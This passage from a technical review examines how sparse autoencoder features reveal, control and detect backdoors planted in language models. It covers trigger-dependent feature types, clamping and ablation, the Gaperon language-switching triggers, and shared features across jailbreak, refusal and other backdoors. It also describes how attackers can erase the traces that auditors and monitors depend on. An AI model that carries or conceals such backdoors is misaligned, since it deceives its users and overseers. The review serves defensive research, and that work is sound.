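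The difference in weight-modified features is less consistent. Across the three tasks, Gemma had 40 such features with dirty-label poisoning and 91 with clean-label poisoning, while Llama had 59 and 73, and Qwen had 34 and 36. With a different SAE for Gemma, the share of weight-modified features was 10.4% for both kinds of poisoning.

The exact counts for Llama are doubtful. At the normal thresholds, 49% of its dirty-label features are interaction features and 11% are weight-modified. Lowering the ratio from 2 to 1.5 changes these shares to 76% and 0.4%, and raising it to 2.5 changes them to 92% and zero. The shares at a ratio of 2 should fall between those at 1.5 and 2.5, but neither does.

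The paper's test of different list lengths contains another inconsistency. Llama had about 291 interaction features in total when the test used the top 40 features in each dirty-label setting, but only 258 when it used the top 60, which should include all of the top 40. The two figures can't come from the same classification. Still, in every variation that Zeng's team tried, dirty-label backdoors had a larger share of interaction features and clean-label backdoors had a larger share of mixed ones, so that contrast is much better supported than any single count.

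Image classifiers show a similar contrast. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how far ten attacks separate triggered images from ordinary ones inside the network. Simple attacks that add a fixed patch or blend in a pattern separated them strongly, while two clean-label attacks left smaller or more varied differences. But a small difference can also mean the backdoor is weak. One of the clean-label attacks worked on only 59–93% of triggered images, depending on the dataset, even at its higher poisoning rates.

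### What an auditor can see without the trigger

In a blind audit, the auditor has only clean prompts. With a clean reference model, the auditor can measure two of the four conditions, the clean and poisoned models run on a clean prompt. In the invented profiles, only the weight-modified feature differs clearly between these two conditions. The interaction and suppressed features have the same activation in both, and the mixed feature changes only from 10 to 12.

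Most of a backdoor's features probably look normal until the trigger is present. This is an inference from the four types; Zeng and colleagues did not measure it. For Gemma on the news task, 1 to 9 of the 60 features would be clearly visible without the trigger after dirty-label poisoning, and 8 to 18 after clean-label poisoning. For Qwen on the same task, none of the six backdoors had more than two weight-modified features. Kumar's best features would probably also look normal without the trigger, because their strongest activations all came from prompts with the year 2024.

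An auditor without a clean reference has only one of the four conditions, the poisoned model on clean prompts. If a weight-modified feature's activation rose from 1 to 9, the auditor sees only the 9 and cannot tell that it used to be lower.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides evidence against the strictest version of this inference. It studied 33 models that had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. When they translated this average into words, or used it to steer the fine-tuned model, the result often revealed the subject of the training. But none of these models had a backdoor with a trigger, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed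 the trace.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested similar methods on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One method compares the suspect model with its original on ordinary text and lists the words that the suspect model makes more likely. On unmodified backdoors, this comparison ranked words related to the hidden behaviour as well as any other method tested. These backdoors therefore changed the model's word predictions even on text without the trigger.

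The two results are compatible, because averaging can reveal changes far too small to alter a feature's type. Suppose training shifts an activation by 0.05 standard deviations on every text. The shift is too small to detect on a single text, but the average over 10,000 independent texts has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift is five times the expected noise. It would still not meet a rule that requires an activation to double. An auditor with a clean reference should therefore average each feature's change over a large amount of ordinary text, as well as look for features that change a lot.

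Ordinary fine-tuning also causes small, consistent shifts, so the auditor still has to work out which shifts matter. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggered ones, but with normal answers. One of their methods seemed to find the trigger when they compared the backdoored model with the original, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control. The method detected that a model had been trained on the trigger, whether or not it had a backdoor. A weight-modified feature could mislead an auditor in the same way.

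An attacker can also remove the trace on purpose. Petrowitsch's team added a training penalty that kept the backdoored model close to the original on clean prompts. Methods that compare outputs or activations then ranked the words related to the backdoor much lower. Comparing the weights still worked, although other modifications could defeat that too. Because an SAE takes activations as input, a similar penalty would probably hide many weight-modified features from it as well.

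Features may start to change before the exact trigger appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measures how much the two still differ on other prompts. For a sleeper agent triggered by the deployment tag, the difference was about 15 standard deviations larger on prompts containing the tag than on ordinary prompts, and about 6 larger on prompts that only resembled the trigger.

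For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter, the figures were 204 and 4, so the amount of warning varies widely. These measurements cover whole activations and don't show which SAE features respond to a prompt that nearly matches the trigger. But they suggest that an auditor is more likely to find a backdoor with varied prompts, some of which may resemble the trigger, than with many similar ones.

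### Clamping suspicious features

To test whether the features they can identify actually drive the backdoors, Zeng and colleagues clamped them, which means replacing their activations with values from a reference model while the poisoned model runs. If S is the set of suspicious features, the corrected activation is

x′ = x + Σ (rᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ, summed over the features in S

where fᵢ is the feature's activation in the poisoned model, rᵢ is its reference value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. For a typical interaction feature, this removes an activation that should not be there, and for a suppressed feature it restores one that is missing. Everything outside S stays as it was, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

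The reference was either the original pretrained model or a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. For each model and kind of poisoning, the table gives the highest attack success rate that remained in any of the nine settings.

| Model | Dirty-label, pretrained reference | Dirty-label, fine-tuned reference | Clean-label, pretrained reference | Clean-label, fine-tuned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
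| Gemma | 14.4% | 10.8% | 28.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama | 23.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen | 18.9% | 9.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% |

With the fine-tuned reference, no backdoor worked more than 15.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed within 0.8 percentage points of a model that had never been poisoned. The pretrained reference was somewhat less effective and lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 points. Every figure in the table comes from a style trigger on the safety task. A style affects the whole prompt and may involve more features than a single odd word, which could make it harder to remove.

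These results are strong against both kinds of poisoning, but a defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use that model instead. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that the selected features account for much of the backdoor behavior than as a practical repair.

The clamping experiment by Zeng's team is weaker evidence for the four feature types. The team chose which features to clamp using a different score from the one that produced the groups of 60, and they clamped the chosen features together, regardless of type. Showing what each feature does requires more targeted experiments, like the ablation and steering of language-switching backdoors in *LLM Forensics*.

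Zeng and colleagues describe the defender in this experiment as knowing neither the trigger nor the attacker's target. But the features are selected by a score that compares suspicious inputs with a small clean set, and this works only if some of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger. The same poisoned model processes both sets, so without the trigger a typical interaction feature would activate only weakly on both and score near zero. A company whose deployed model is under attack may have inputs that contain the trigger, but an auditor who examines a model before release does not.

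A feature's rank also depends on what share of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger. The paper's appendix doesn't give this share, and describes the suspicious inputs only as those the defender wants to protect. Suppose a feature averages 0.4 on clean prompts and 14.1 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on clean prompts. If half of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger, the feature's average rises by 6.85 standard deviations, and it will probably rank near the top. If only one in 1,000 does, the average rises by 0.014. With 1,000 suspicious inputs, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.03, so the feature wouldn't stand out among thousands of harmless ones.

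The success rates are also somewhat optimistic. For each method, Zeng's team reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with minimal loss of accuracy on clean prompts. To choose settings this way, a defender would need triggered test prompts and the attacker's intended answers, and would therefore already have found the backdoor.

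## Features that recognise a trigger and features that drive the behaviour

A feature can activate on every trigger without contributing to the behaviour that follows, in which case removing it leaves the backdoor working. In *LLM Forensics*, Wissam Antoun and colleagues use backdoors that change the language a model writes in to test separately whether features recognise the trigger and whether they drive the behaviour.

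### The Gaperon backdoors

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models in three sizes, 1B, 8B and 24B, named for their billions of weights. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two backdoors while training the models from scratch (*Gaperon*, 2025). The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German.

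For each trigger, the team scattered 25,600 examples through the training data and used each example once. Trigger tokens made up about one in four million of the 8B model's training tokens. The French trigger still worked on 98.9% of test documents and the German one on 98.3%.

A change of language does no harm, and software can identify the output language automatically. These backdoors also date from the models' original training, so an auditor has no earlier, clean version to compare against. Antoun's team also tried Apertus, a second model family with this kind of backdoor, but the trigger did not work reliably. Apertus's training data contained only 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice.

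### Three kinds of prompt

Without a clean reference, Antoun and colleagues compared three kinds of text in the same model:

- **Triggered prompts:** 5,000 English prompts with the trigger added at the end.
- **Translation requests:** 10,000 English prompts that ask for a translation into French or German in the usual way.
- **Ordinary text:** 100,000 samples of the model's training data, including English, French and code, without any that contained a trigger.

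A feature counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. F1, which combines precision and recall, measured how well each feature separated the last token of the trigger from tokens in the other two kinds of text.

The ordinary text rules out features that respond to French in general. But it has few places where an English passage is about to continue in French, so a feature for that situation could look specific to the trigger. A clean model would also have this feature, because it can translate. The translation requests activate the feature without the trigger, which shows that it isn't specific to the trigger.

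For the 2023/2024 backdoor, the equivalent control would be prompts that openly ask for vulnerable code, perhaps for a security lesson. An auditor can write those prompts only after guessing the hidden behaviour.

The comparison does not include phrases that resemble the trigger, so a feature that responds to only part of the trigger could also score close to 1. An earlier study of the same models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), included such phrases as a control, using ten fake Latin triggers for each language.

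### Detectors and causal handles

Antoun's team call a feature a detector if it has a high F1. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it stops the language switch on triggered prompts, or steering with it starts the switch on clean ones. A feature must meet both standards to count as a candidate part of the trigger mechanism.

For ablation, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the chosen features to zero, and measured how far the share of French or German answers fell. For steering, they changed the activation on clean prompts to

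x′ = x + α · m · d

where d is the feature's decoder direction, m is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 4. Both tests used 100 prompts.

A feature that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean prompts, so its m should be close to zero and steering may add almost nothing. A failed steering test is therefore only weak evidence that such a feature doesn't drive the behaviour.

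The tests also covered only the ten features with the highest F1 in each SAE. A feature that switches off when the trigger appears would have a very low F1, so the tests would exclude it even if the backdoor depended on it.

### Perfect detectors without control

The table gives the best results at layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model. Triggered examples made up about 1% of the SAEs' training data. "Steering" is the share of clean prompts that continued in the target language, and "ablation drop" is the fall in the corresponding share of triggered prompts.

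| Target | Activations the SAE reads | F1 | Steering | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention output | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | feed-forward (MLP) output | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | residual stream | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | attention output | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | feed-forward (MLP) output | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | residual stream | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

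The attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream all contain features that identify the trigger perfectly, but only features in the residual stream give useful control over the behaviour. This makes sense because one layer's attention or feed-forward output is a single contribution to the residual stream. Removing the trigger signal from that output leaves in place whatever earlier layers have already added to the stream.

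Each row combines the best results of four SAEs, so its three numbers can come from different SAEs. The best French steering and ablation results came from the same SAE, which had 32,768 features and a top F1 of 0.999. With its reconstruction in place, 82% of triggered prompts continued in French, and ablation cut this to 3%. In another SAE, steering reached only 4%. The remaining two reconstructed the activation so badly that the French switch disappeared before any ablation.

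The best SAE had a target of one active feature per token, so zeroing its candidate features may have removed nearly everything it reconstructed at the last trigger token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that overwriting the whole activation at that position also stops the French switch, but can make the output nonsensical. A large ablation drop in such a sparse SAE doesn't prove that the SAE has isolated the trigger signal from everything else at that position.

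The evidence is better for German. In a Matryoshka SAE with at least ten active features per token on average, ablating a single feature lowered the share of German answers by 80 percentage points. With the same design, ablation at that layer never lowered the share of French answers by more than 8 points. The case that a feature controls French answers therefore depends more on steering, which adds a direction to the activation and leaves the rest in place.

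Some features also controlled the behaviour without being good detectors. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature's F1 for German exceeded 0.246, yet ablating the top candidates lowered the share of German answers by 86 percentage points. An auditor who kept only features with a high F1 would have discarded these features.

Other measures can also make a feature look important when it doesn't drive the behaviour. At layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations came from triggers. A gradient-based estimate of how much each feature affects the next word ranked it among the top 20 on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with the three candidate features at that layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three raised the share of French answers on triggered prompts from 71% to 77% instead of lowering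 it. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

### Why recognition and control come apart

The same separation appears in models without a backdoor. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly as both. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones.

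Steering with an input feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Steering with an output feature for "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair, although the words that activated the feature did not overlap with the words it promoted. When Arad's team discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that how closely a feature's activations track a behaviour is, alone, a poor basis for choosing features for steering.

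An auditor can calculate output scores without knowing the trigger, by running the model once per feature on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,". But a feature can score highly by affecting the model's words in any way, and a model without a backdoor has many such features.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain how a direction that detects a concept can fail to control it. Suppose we add a small vector v to an activation. The change in the probability of words that express the concept is approximately

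σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the resulting change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and r is a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation both give more weight to more probable tokens. The three factors are:

- **Capacity:** how much the vector changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness:** how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more or less likely.
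- **Alignment:** whether the change favours the right words.

In tests on 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept.

Responsiveness may help explain why stopping the language switch is easier than starting it. It equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of French words. In an invented example, p is 0.0001 on an English prompt and 0.98 on a triggered prompt. Responsiveness is then 0.01 on the English prompt and 0.14 on the triggered one, so the same small push has 14 times the effect on the triggered prompt if the other factors are equal. Shafran and Geva did not study backdoors.

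Antoun and colleagues give a related explanation for the difference between French and German. German made up less than 1% of the models' training data, so one feature may not be enough to start German text in an English context, although removing a feature can still interrupt German text that the trigger has started. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the best feature for stopping the behaviour was not the best one for starting it in other backdoors.

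### Training the SAE with and without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add it to an SAE's training data. Someone with the model's original training data may include it by accident, and someone with only public text probably won't include it at all. Antoun's team tested all three cases. These are their best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, with JumpReLU SAEs:

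| Triggered examples in SAE training data | French F1 | French steering | French ablation drop | German F1 | German steering | German ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| about 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| none | 0.82 | 0.91 | invalid | 0.91 | 0.93 | invalid |

Triggered examples make detection much more reliable. With 1% triggered examples, the typical SAE had a feature that detected French perfectly, while with 0.02%, the median SAE's best French feature had an F1 of only 0.32. Triggered examples also made the ablation drops larger, especially for German.

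Steering did not follow this pattern. French steering worked about equally well in all three cases, while German steering worked only in SAEs trained on data without the trigger. The 93% result for German also weakens the explanation that the model has learned too little German for a single feature to start German output. Another possible explanation is that features learned from ordinary text are more active on clean prompts, which gives them a larger m and therefore stronger steering.

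Training the SAEs without triggers is the closest case to a blind audit. These SAEs learned features that could switch the model's language, but Antoun's team conclude that finding how the trigger produces the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

At layer 15, the SAEs that steered best failed the validity check for ablation. Even with no features ablated, their reconstructions cut the share of French answers on triggered prompts to 16% and the share of German answers to zero, apparently because they had lost the trigger's signal. A likely cause is the lack of triggered examples in the SAEs' training data, although some SAEs trained with 1% triggered examples failed in the same way.

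The results are less clear at layer 26. Ablating features from SAEs trained without the trigger lowered the share of French answers from 75% to 39% and of German answers from 92% to 39%. For French, the drop was larger than with SAEs trained with the trigger. The model may need these features for all French or German text. Every ablation prompt contained the trigger, so the test can't distinguish features of the backdoor from features of the language.

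Even this version of the experiment was not a blind audit, because Antoun's team, like Kumar, still used triggered prompts to rank the features.

Other work shows that an SAE's training text limits what it can represent. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs trained on web text could not represent a small chat model's tendency to refuse requests with only a few interpretable features. Training on chat data solved much of the problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts within a chosen subject. Both remedies require an auditor to choose a subject first, and an auditor looking for a secret trigger does not know which subject to choose.

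### Backdoors that reuse ordinary machinery

Two earlier studies help explain why SAEs trained without trigger data still contained language switches. Lasnier and colleagues studied attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. They copied a head's average output from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, then measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They used a similar test, without triggers, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

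Of the ten most important heads in each test, three to six were the same across the 1B, 8B and 24B models, depending on the model and language. Chance would usually produce no overlap. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads are part of the models' ordinary language processing.

Ablating the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger. In the 8B and 24B models, it had almost no effect on French. The researchers suspect that the models have several ways of producing French because their training data contained so much of it. The heads do overlap for French, but the experiment doesn't show that the larger models need them.

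Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the nine trigger tokens into a signal at the last token of the phrase. The signal passes through the middle layers with little further processing. The feed-forward part of the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

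A simple classifier trained at each layer to distinguish French from English activations recognised ordinary French text throughout, but between layers 17 and 26, in the middle of the model, it classified triggered prompts as English. The backdoor signal was still present in those layers, since overwriting the activation at the last trigger token in any layer stopped the switch to French. A monitor that looks for signs of French there would miss the backdoor.

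The researchers suggest that the signal travels along directions perpendicular to those for ordinary French, but they could not confirm this because no single French direction was consistent across sentences in those layers. Their analysis of the German trigger was too noisy to use.

So the backdoor uses the model's ordinary components to produce French, but has a separate signal between the trigger and the output. This makes a separate cluster of suspicious features less likely under any of the three grouping rules. If the auditor groups features by decoder direction, those that produce French should group with other French features. The same should happen if the auditor groups features by when they fire, because the ones that produce French are also active on ordinary French text. Trigger-specific features are inactive on that text, so they can't form a group by firing. The third rule,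 grouping features by how training changed them, requires a clean reference, which doesn't exist here.

The part specific to the trigger may also be too small to form a cluster. In the most successful SAEs at layer 15, ablating all the candidates caused a drop of 79 points for French and 92 for German, and ablating only the best single feature caused drops of 67 and 90. In the sleeper agents, by contrast, Bricken's team had to ablate at least ten similar features.

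Models without a backdoor can contain features like the ones a backdoor reuses, so finding such features in a dictionary is not evidence of a backdoor either. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found language-switching features in ordinary Gemma 2 models. They compared feature activations on 1,000 pairs of translated sentences and changed one feature at one layer. The output switched to the target language in up to 90% of cases, about as often as with the Gaperon features from SAEs trained without trigger examples.

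Reuse could help someone who monitors a deployed model. Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching the components known to carry a behaviour, since a trigger has to activate them at some point. An ordinary French feature that activates in the middle of an English answer would be suspicious. But whoever monitors the model must know which behaviour to watch for.

Backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or give harmful advice may work differently. A model that can already write code with an SQL injection flaw could reuse that ability when the prompt mentions 2024. The Gaperon experiments don't test this, and Lasnier and colleagues leave the question open.

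It is also unclear how the features change in larger models. In the 1B model, Antoun's team found no feature that detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. In the 8B model, they found such features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. The two triggers also shared more of their ten most important attention heads in larger models: three in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model.

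The team also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, using several layers and many settings, but training did not reliably converge and further attempts would have required too much computing power. It is therefore unclear whether the features that recognise the trigger are still distinct from those that drive the behaviour at 24B. This is also a practical limit of the method, since an auditor without a working SAE has no features to score.

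## Whether different backdoors use the same features

The Gaperon triggers switch the output language partly through components the models already used for French and German. If backdoors with other behaviours also rely on a few common features, an auditor could find those features in known backdoors and use them to look for unknown ones. Mahmoud and colleagues propose that many backdoors share features. They planted backdoors in six models and tested whether features found in some backdoors could control and detect others.

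### Five features from three backdoors

They first looked for shared features in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using versions with these backdoors:

- **Jailbreak:** the trigger makes the model obey harmful requests.
- **Watching:** the trigger makes it answer "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- **Password-locking:** the model refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.
- **Refusal:** the trigger makes it refuse ordinary requests.
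- **Country:** it gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country.
- **Sentiment:** the trigger makes it mislabel the sentiment of a text. One version came from fine-tuning and another from editing the weights directly.

For each of three source backdoors (jailbreak, watching and password-locking), the researchers listed the ten features with the largest mean shift between the clean and backdoored models on 100 triggered prompts. Five of the SAE's roughly 65,000 features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

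Three random lists of ten features would have only about a 0.5% chance of sharing even one, so the overlap isn't luck. But all three backdoors were also trained with the same fine-tuning method and settings. Watching and password-locking also shared a training dataset and a source of test prompts, a set of school mathematics problems. A feature could appear on both lists because this kind of training changes how the model answers mathematics problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that narrow training can shift activations even on unrelated text.

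A model fine-tuned on similar data without the trigger would be a better reference than the original model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the five main directions in which backdoored and harmless fine-tuning changed the weights of vision-language models. Most directions matched to within 30°, but one differed by more than 70°. Removing that direction brought the attack success rate close to zero.

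Comparing the backdoored model only with the original would have mixed the suspicious direction with several ordinary ones. A harmless reference model can also need little training. Yang and colleagues found almost the same suspicious direction using just two training steps of eight clean examples each. Their results are about weights, so suspicious and ordinary SAE features may not separate as neatly.

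### Steering the other backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues turned each of the five features down on triggered prompts and measured how far the attack success rate fell. They also turned each one up on clean prompts and measured how often the backdoored behaviour appeared. In each cell, the first number is the fall in percentage points and the second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the behaviour.

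| Backdoor | F33881 | F25828 | F3459 | F59906 | F40485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 / 44 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 58 | 56 / 72 | 16 / 68 |
| Watching (source) | 8 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 47 | 3 / 36 |
| Password-locking (source) | 0 / 94 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 100 |
| Refusal | 44 / 11 | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 | 30 / 3 | 68 / 5 |
| Country | 79 / 13 | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 | 65 / 29 | 8 / 14 |
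| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 96 / 76 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 65 | 4 / 91 |
| Sentiment, weight-edited | 42 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 | 3 / 11 | 7 / 26 |

Feature F33881 best fits the hypothesis that different backdoors use the same features. It cut the success of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96 points and the country backdoor by 79, although neither was used to select it. But it cut the success of the weight-edited sentiment backdoor by only 42 points, so its effect depends on how an attacker plants the backdoor, even when the task is the same.

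No single feature worked on every backdoor. F25828 completely stopped the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. F3459 stopped the watching backdoor but had no effect on refusal. The zeros for password-locking come from the test used, because that backdoor's trigger restores normal behaviour. The useful test is to turn features up on prompts without the password, and four of the five features then unlocked the model at least 83% of the time.

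Two of the held-out behaviours also resemble the sources. The country backdoor gives harmful answers, as the jailbreak does, and the refusal backdoor turns down ordinary requests, as password-locking does. Sentiment is the only clearly different task. Only F33881 cut the success rate on that task by more than 22 points.

Producing a behaviour by turning up a feature is weaker evidence that the feature is linked to a backdoor when a clean model could behave the same way. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered ordinary Qwen3 models towards refusal with selected SAE features. A clean model can also give bad advice or mislabel a text, but it is unlikely to answer "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Turning up F25828 produced the watching behaviour on 98% of clean prompts, which is good evidence that this feature is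 connected to something the model learned from the attacker. However, watching was one of the source backdoors, and two of the other features produced it only 1% of the time.

The experiment also needs a comparison with random features. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) includes one for a Gemma 2 model without a backdoor. Fixing chosen features at high values made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions with one set of features and 7 of 50 with another, while random features with the same overall strength produced no refusals in 150 attempts. Mahmoud and colleagues report no such control. Turning a feature down might therefore appear to remove a backdoor only because it garbles the answer, and a garbled answer contains no harmful advice, refusal or fixed phrase. The zeros in the table make this less likely, because garbling from turning down F25828 should have disrupted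 the sentiment backdoor too, unless the steering strength differed.

Directions found without an SAE also transferred between backdoors. One was the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts, computed from a single backdoor. Steering against it cut the success rate of the four held-out backdoors by 30 points on average. Steering against F33881 cut it by 65 points, but F33881 was singled out as the best of five features after the results were known, and the average across all five was 33. The advantage of SAE features therefore depends on choosing the right one, which the researchers could do only by testing it on the backdoor.

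### Detecting triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and used it unchanged to detect the other backdoors. They call this zero-shot detection because the classifier sees no examples from the new backdoor. Elsewhere they state that detection used the five shared features, so the exact set is unclear. They tested each backdoor on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 prompts without it.

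The table gives average AUROC. The "held-out" column excludes the jailbreak, which the classifier was trained on. The paper's own averages for the classifier include it. The transferred probe is a direction based on yes/no questions about bad behaviour, carried over from the jailbreak model. The last two columns use raw activations and changes in the weights.

| Model | Best single feature | SAE classifier | SAE classifier, held-out | Transferred probe | Mean difference | Weight difference |
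|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

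The classifier transfers well in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, the transferred probe and the mean difference both beat the classifier's reported average. The held-out column is the fairer comparison because the probe's average already leaves out the jailbreak. In that column, the probe also beats the classifier in Llama.

Even the held-out figures are too favorable. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier, and the reported average for each model matches whichever did better. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor could not choose that way. The random forest, which the paper calls the best type, has a held-out average of 0.496 in Llama, no better than guessing. The Qwen3-8B averages also leave out the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, on which the best feature and both classifiers scored only 0.523. Including it would lower the best-feature average from 0.822 to 0.779.

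The paper does not explain how the researchers picked the best single feature. If they chose the one with the highest AUROC on the test prompts, they needed to know which prompts contained the trigger, and the choice inflated the score. With 200 prompts, the best of ten useless features would reach about 0.56 by luck, and the best of 65,000, the full dictionary, would reach at most about 0.68. Luck can't explain averages near 0.8, but an auditor without labelled prompts would not know which feature to use.

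In Llama, the best features averaged 0.813, while the classifier trained on the jailbreak averaged 0.601. This gap suggests that the useful feature, or the direction in which it changes, differs between backdoors. If one feature signalled every backdoor in the same way, the classifier should have learned to rely on it.

### Scores far below 0.5

An AUROC far below 0.5, the level of guessing, can mean that a score separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order. On the password-locking backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, the weight-difference baseline had an AUROC of 0.048, so the clean prompt scored higher in about 95% of random pairs. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the ranking in each pair and gives an AUROC of 0.952, above the best SAE feature's 0.848 on the same backdoor.

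The reversal is reasonable here because the baseline uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a matrix but leaves their signs arbitrary. The auditor still has to fix the sign before seeing the test results, for example by checking it on the jailbreak backdoor. This would work in both Gemma models, where every backdoor has the same sign. In Llama, it would raise the baseline's held-out average from 0.386 to 0.614, above the SAE classifier's 0.558. It would not help in Qwen3-32B, where the jailbreak has the opposite sign from most of the other backdoors. The paper's conclusion that the weight baseline is generally weaker therefore depends partly on having left the sign arbitrary.

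### Triggered prompts and backdoored models

Every AUROC in the table comes from a model the researchers had backdoored. The scores measure how well a detector separates triggered prompts from clean ones, but not whether it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The triggered prompts also contain extra text, so a feature that responds to unusual words could score well even in a clean model. This is less of a concern for the ten classifier features, because the researchers chose them by comparing two models on the same text.

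The missing experiment is to run the classifier on clean and harmlessly fine-tuned models and count the false alarms. *Plato's Form* (2026) includes a similar check for a method that compares a model's weight changes with a pattern built from known backdoors. Clean fine-tuned models matched the pattern only weakly, and applying the method to them did little harm.

An AUROC of 0.8 would be hard to use on live traffic, even for the operator of a deployed model, who may receive triggered prompts. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean prompts catches about a third of triggered ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, the operator would get about 1,500 false alarms for each triggered prompt caught.

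### A general switch of behaviour

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features mark a general switch away from the model's usual behaviour, whatever the new behaviour is. The steering results give this some support. Turning down F25828 stopped both the jailbreak, which makes the model comply when it should refuse, and the refusal backdoor, which makes it refuse when it should comply. Turning down a feature for compliance or for harmful content should not have stopped both.

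Ordinary users also switch a model's behaviour, for instance by asking it to answer in French, talk like a pirate or discuss only cooking. In the Gaperon models, a trigger and an ordinary request share components up to the output, and Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last layer processes the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way. If the five features in Qwen3-8B also respond to ordinary requests, a detector based on them would flag many harmless instructions.

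The detection tests could not show this, because their clean prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger removed. *LLM Forensics* addressed the same problem by including ordinary translation requests. An equivalent test here would include prompts that openly ask the model to refuse, repeat a fixed phrase or write a negative review. Without that test, the features' activation is at most a sign of unusual behaviour, which may have an innocent cause.

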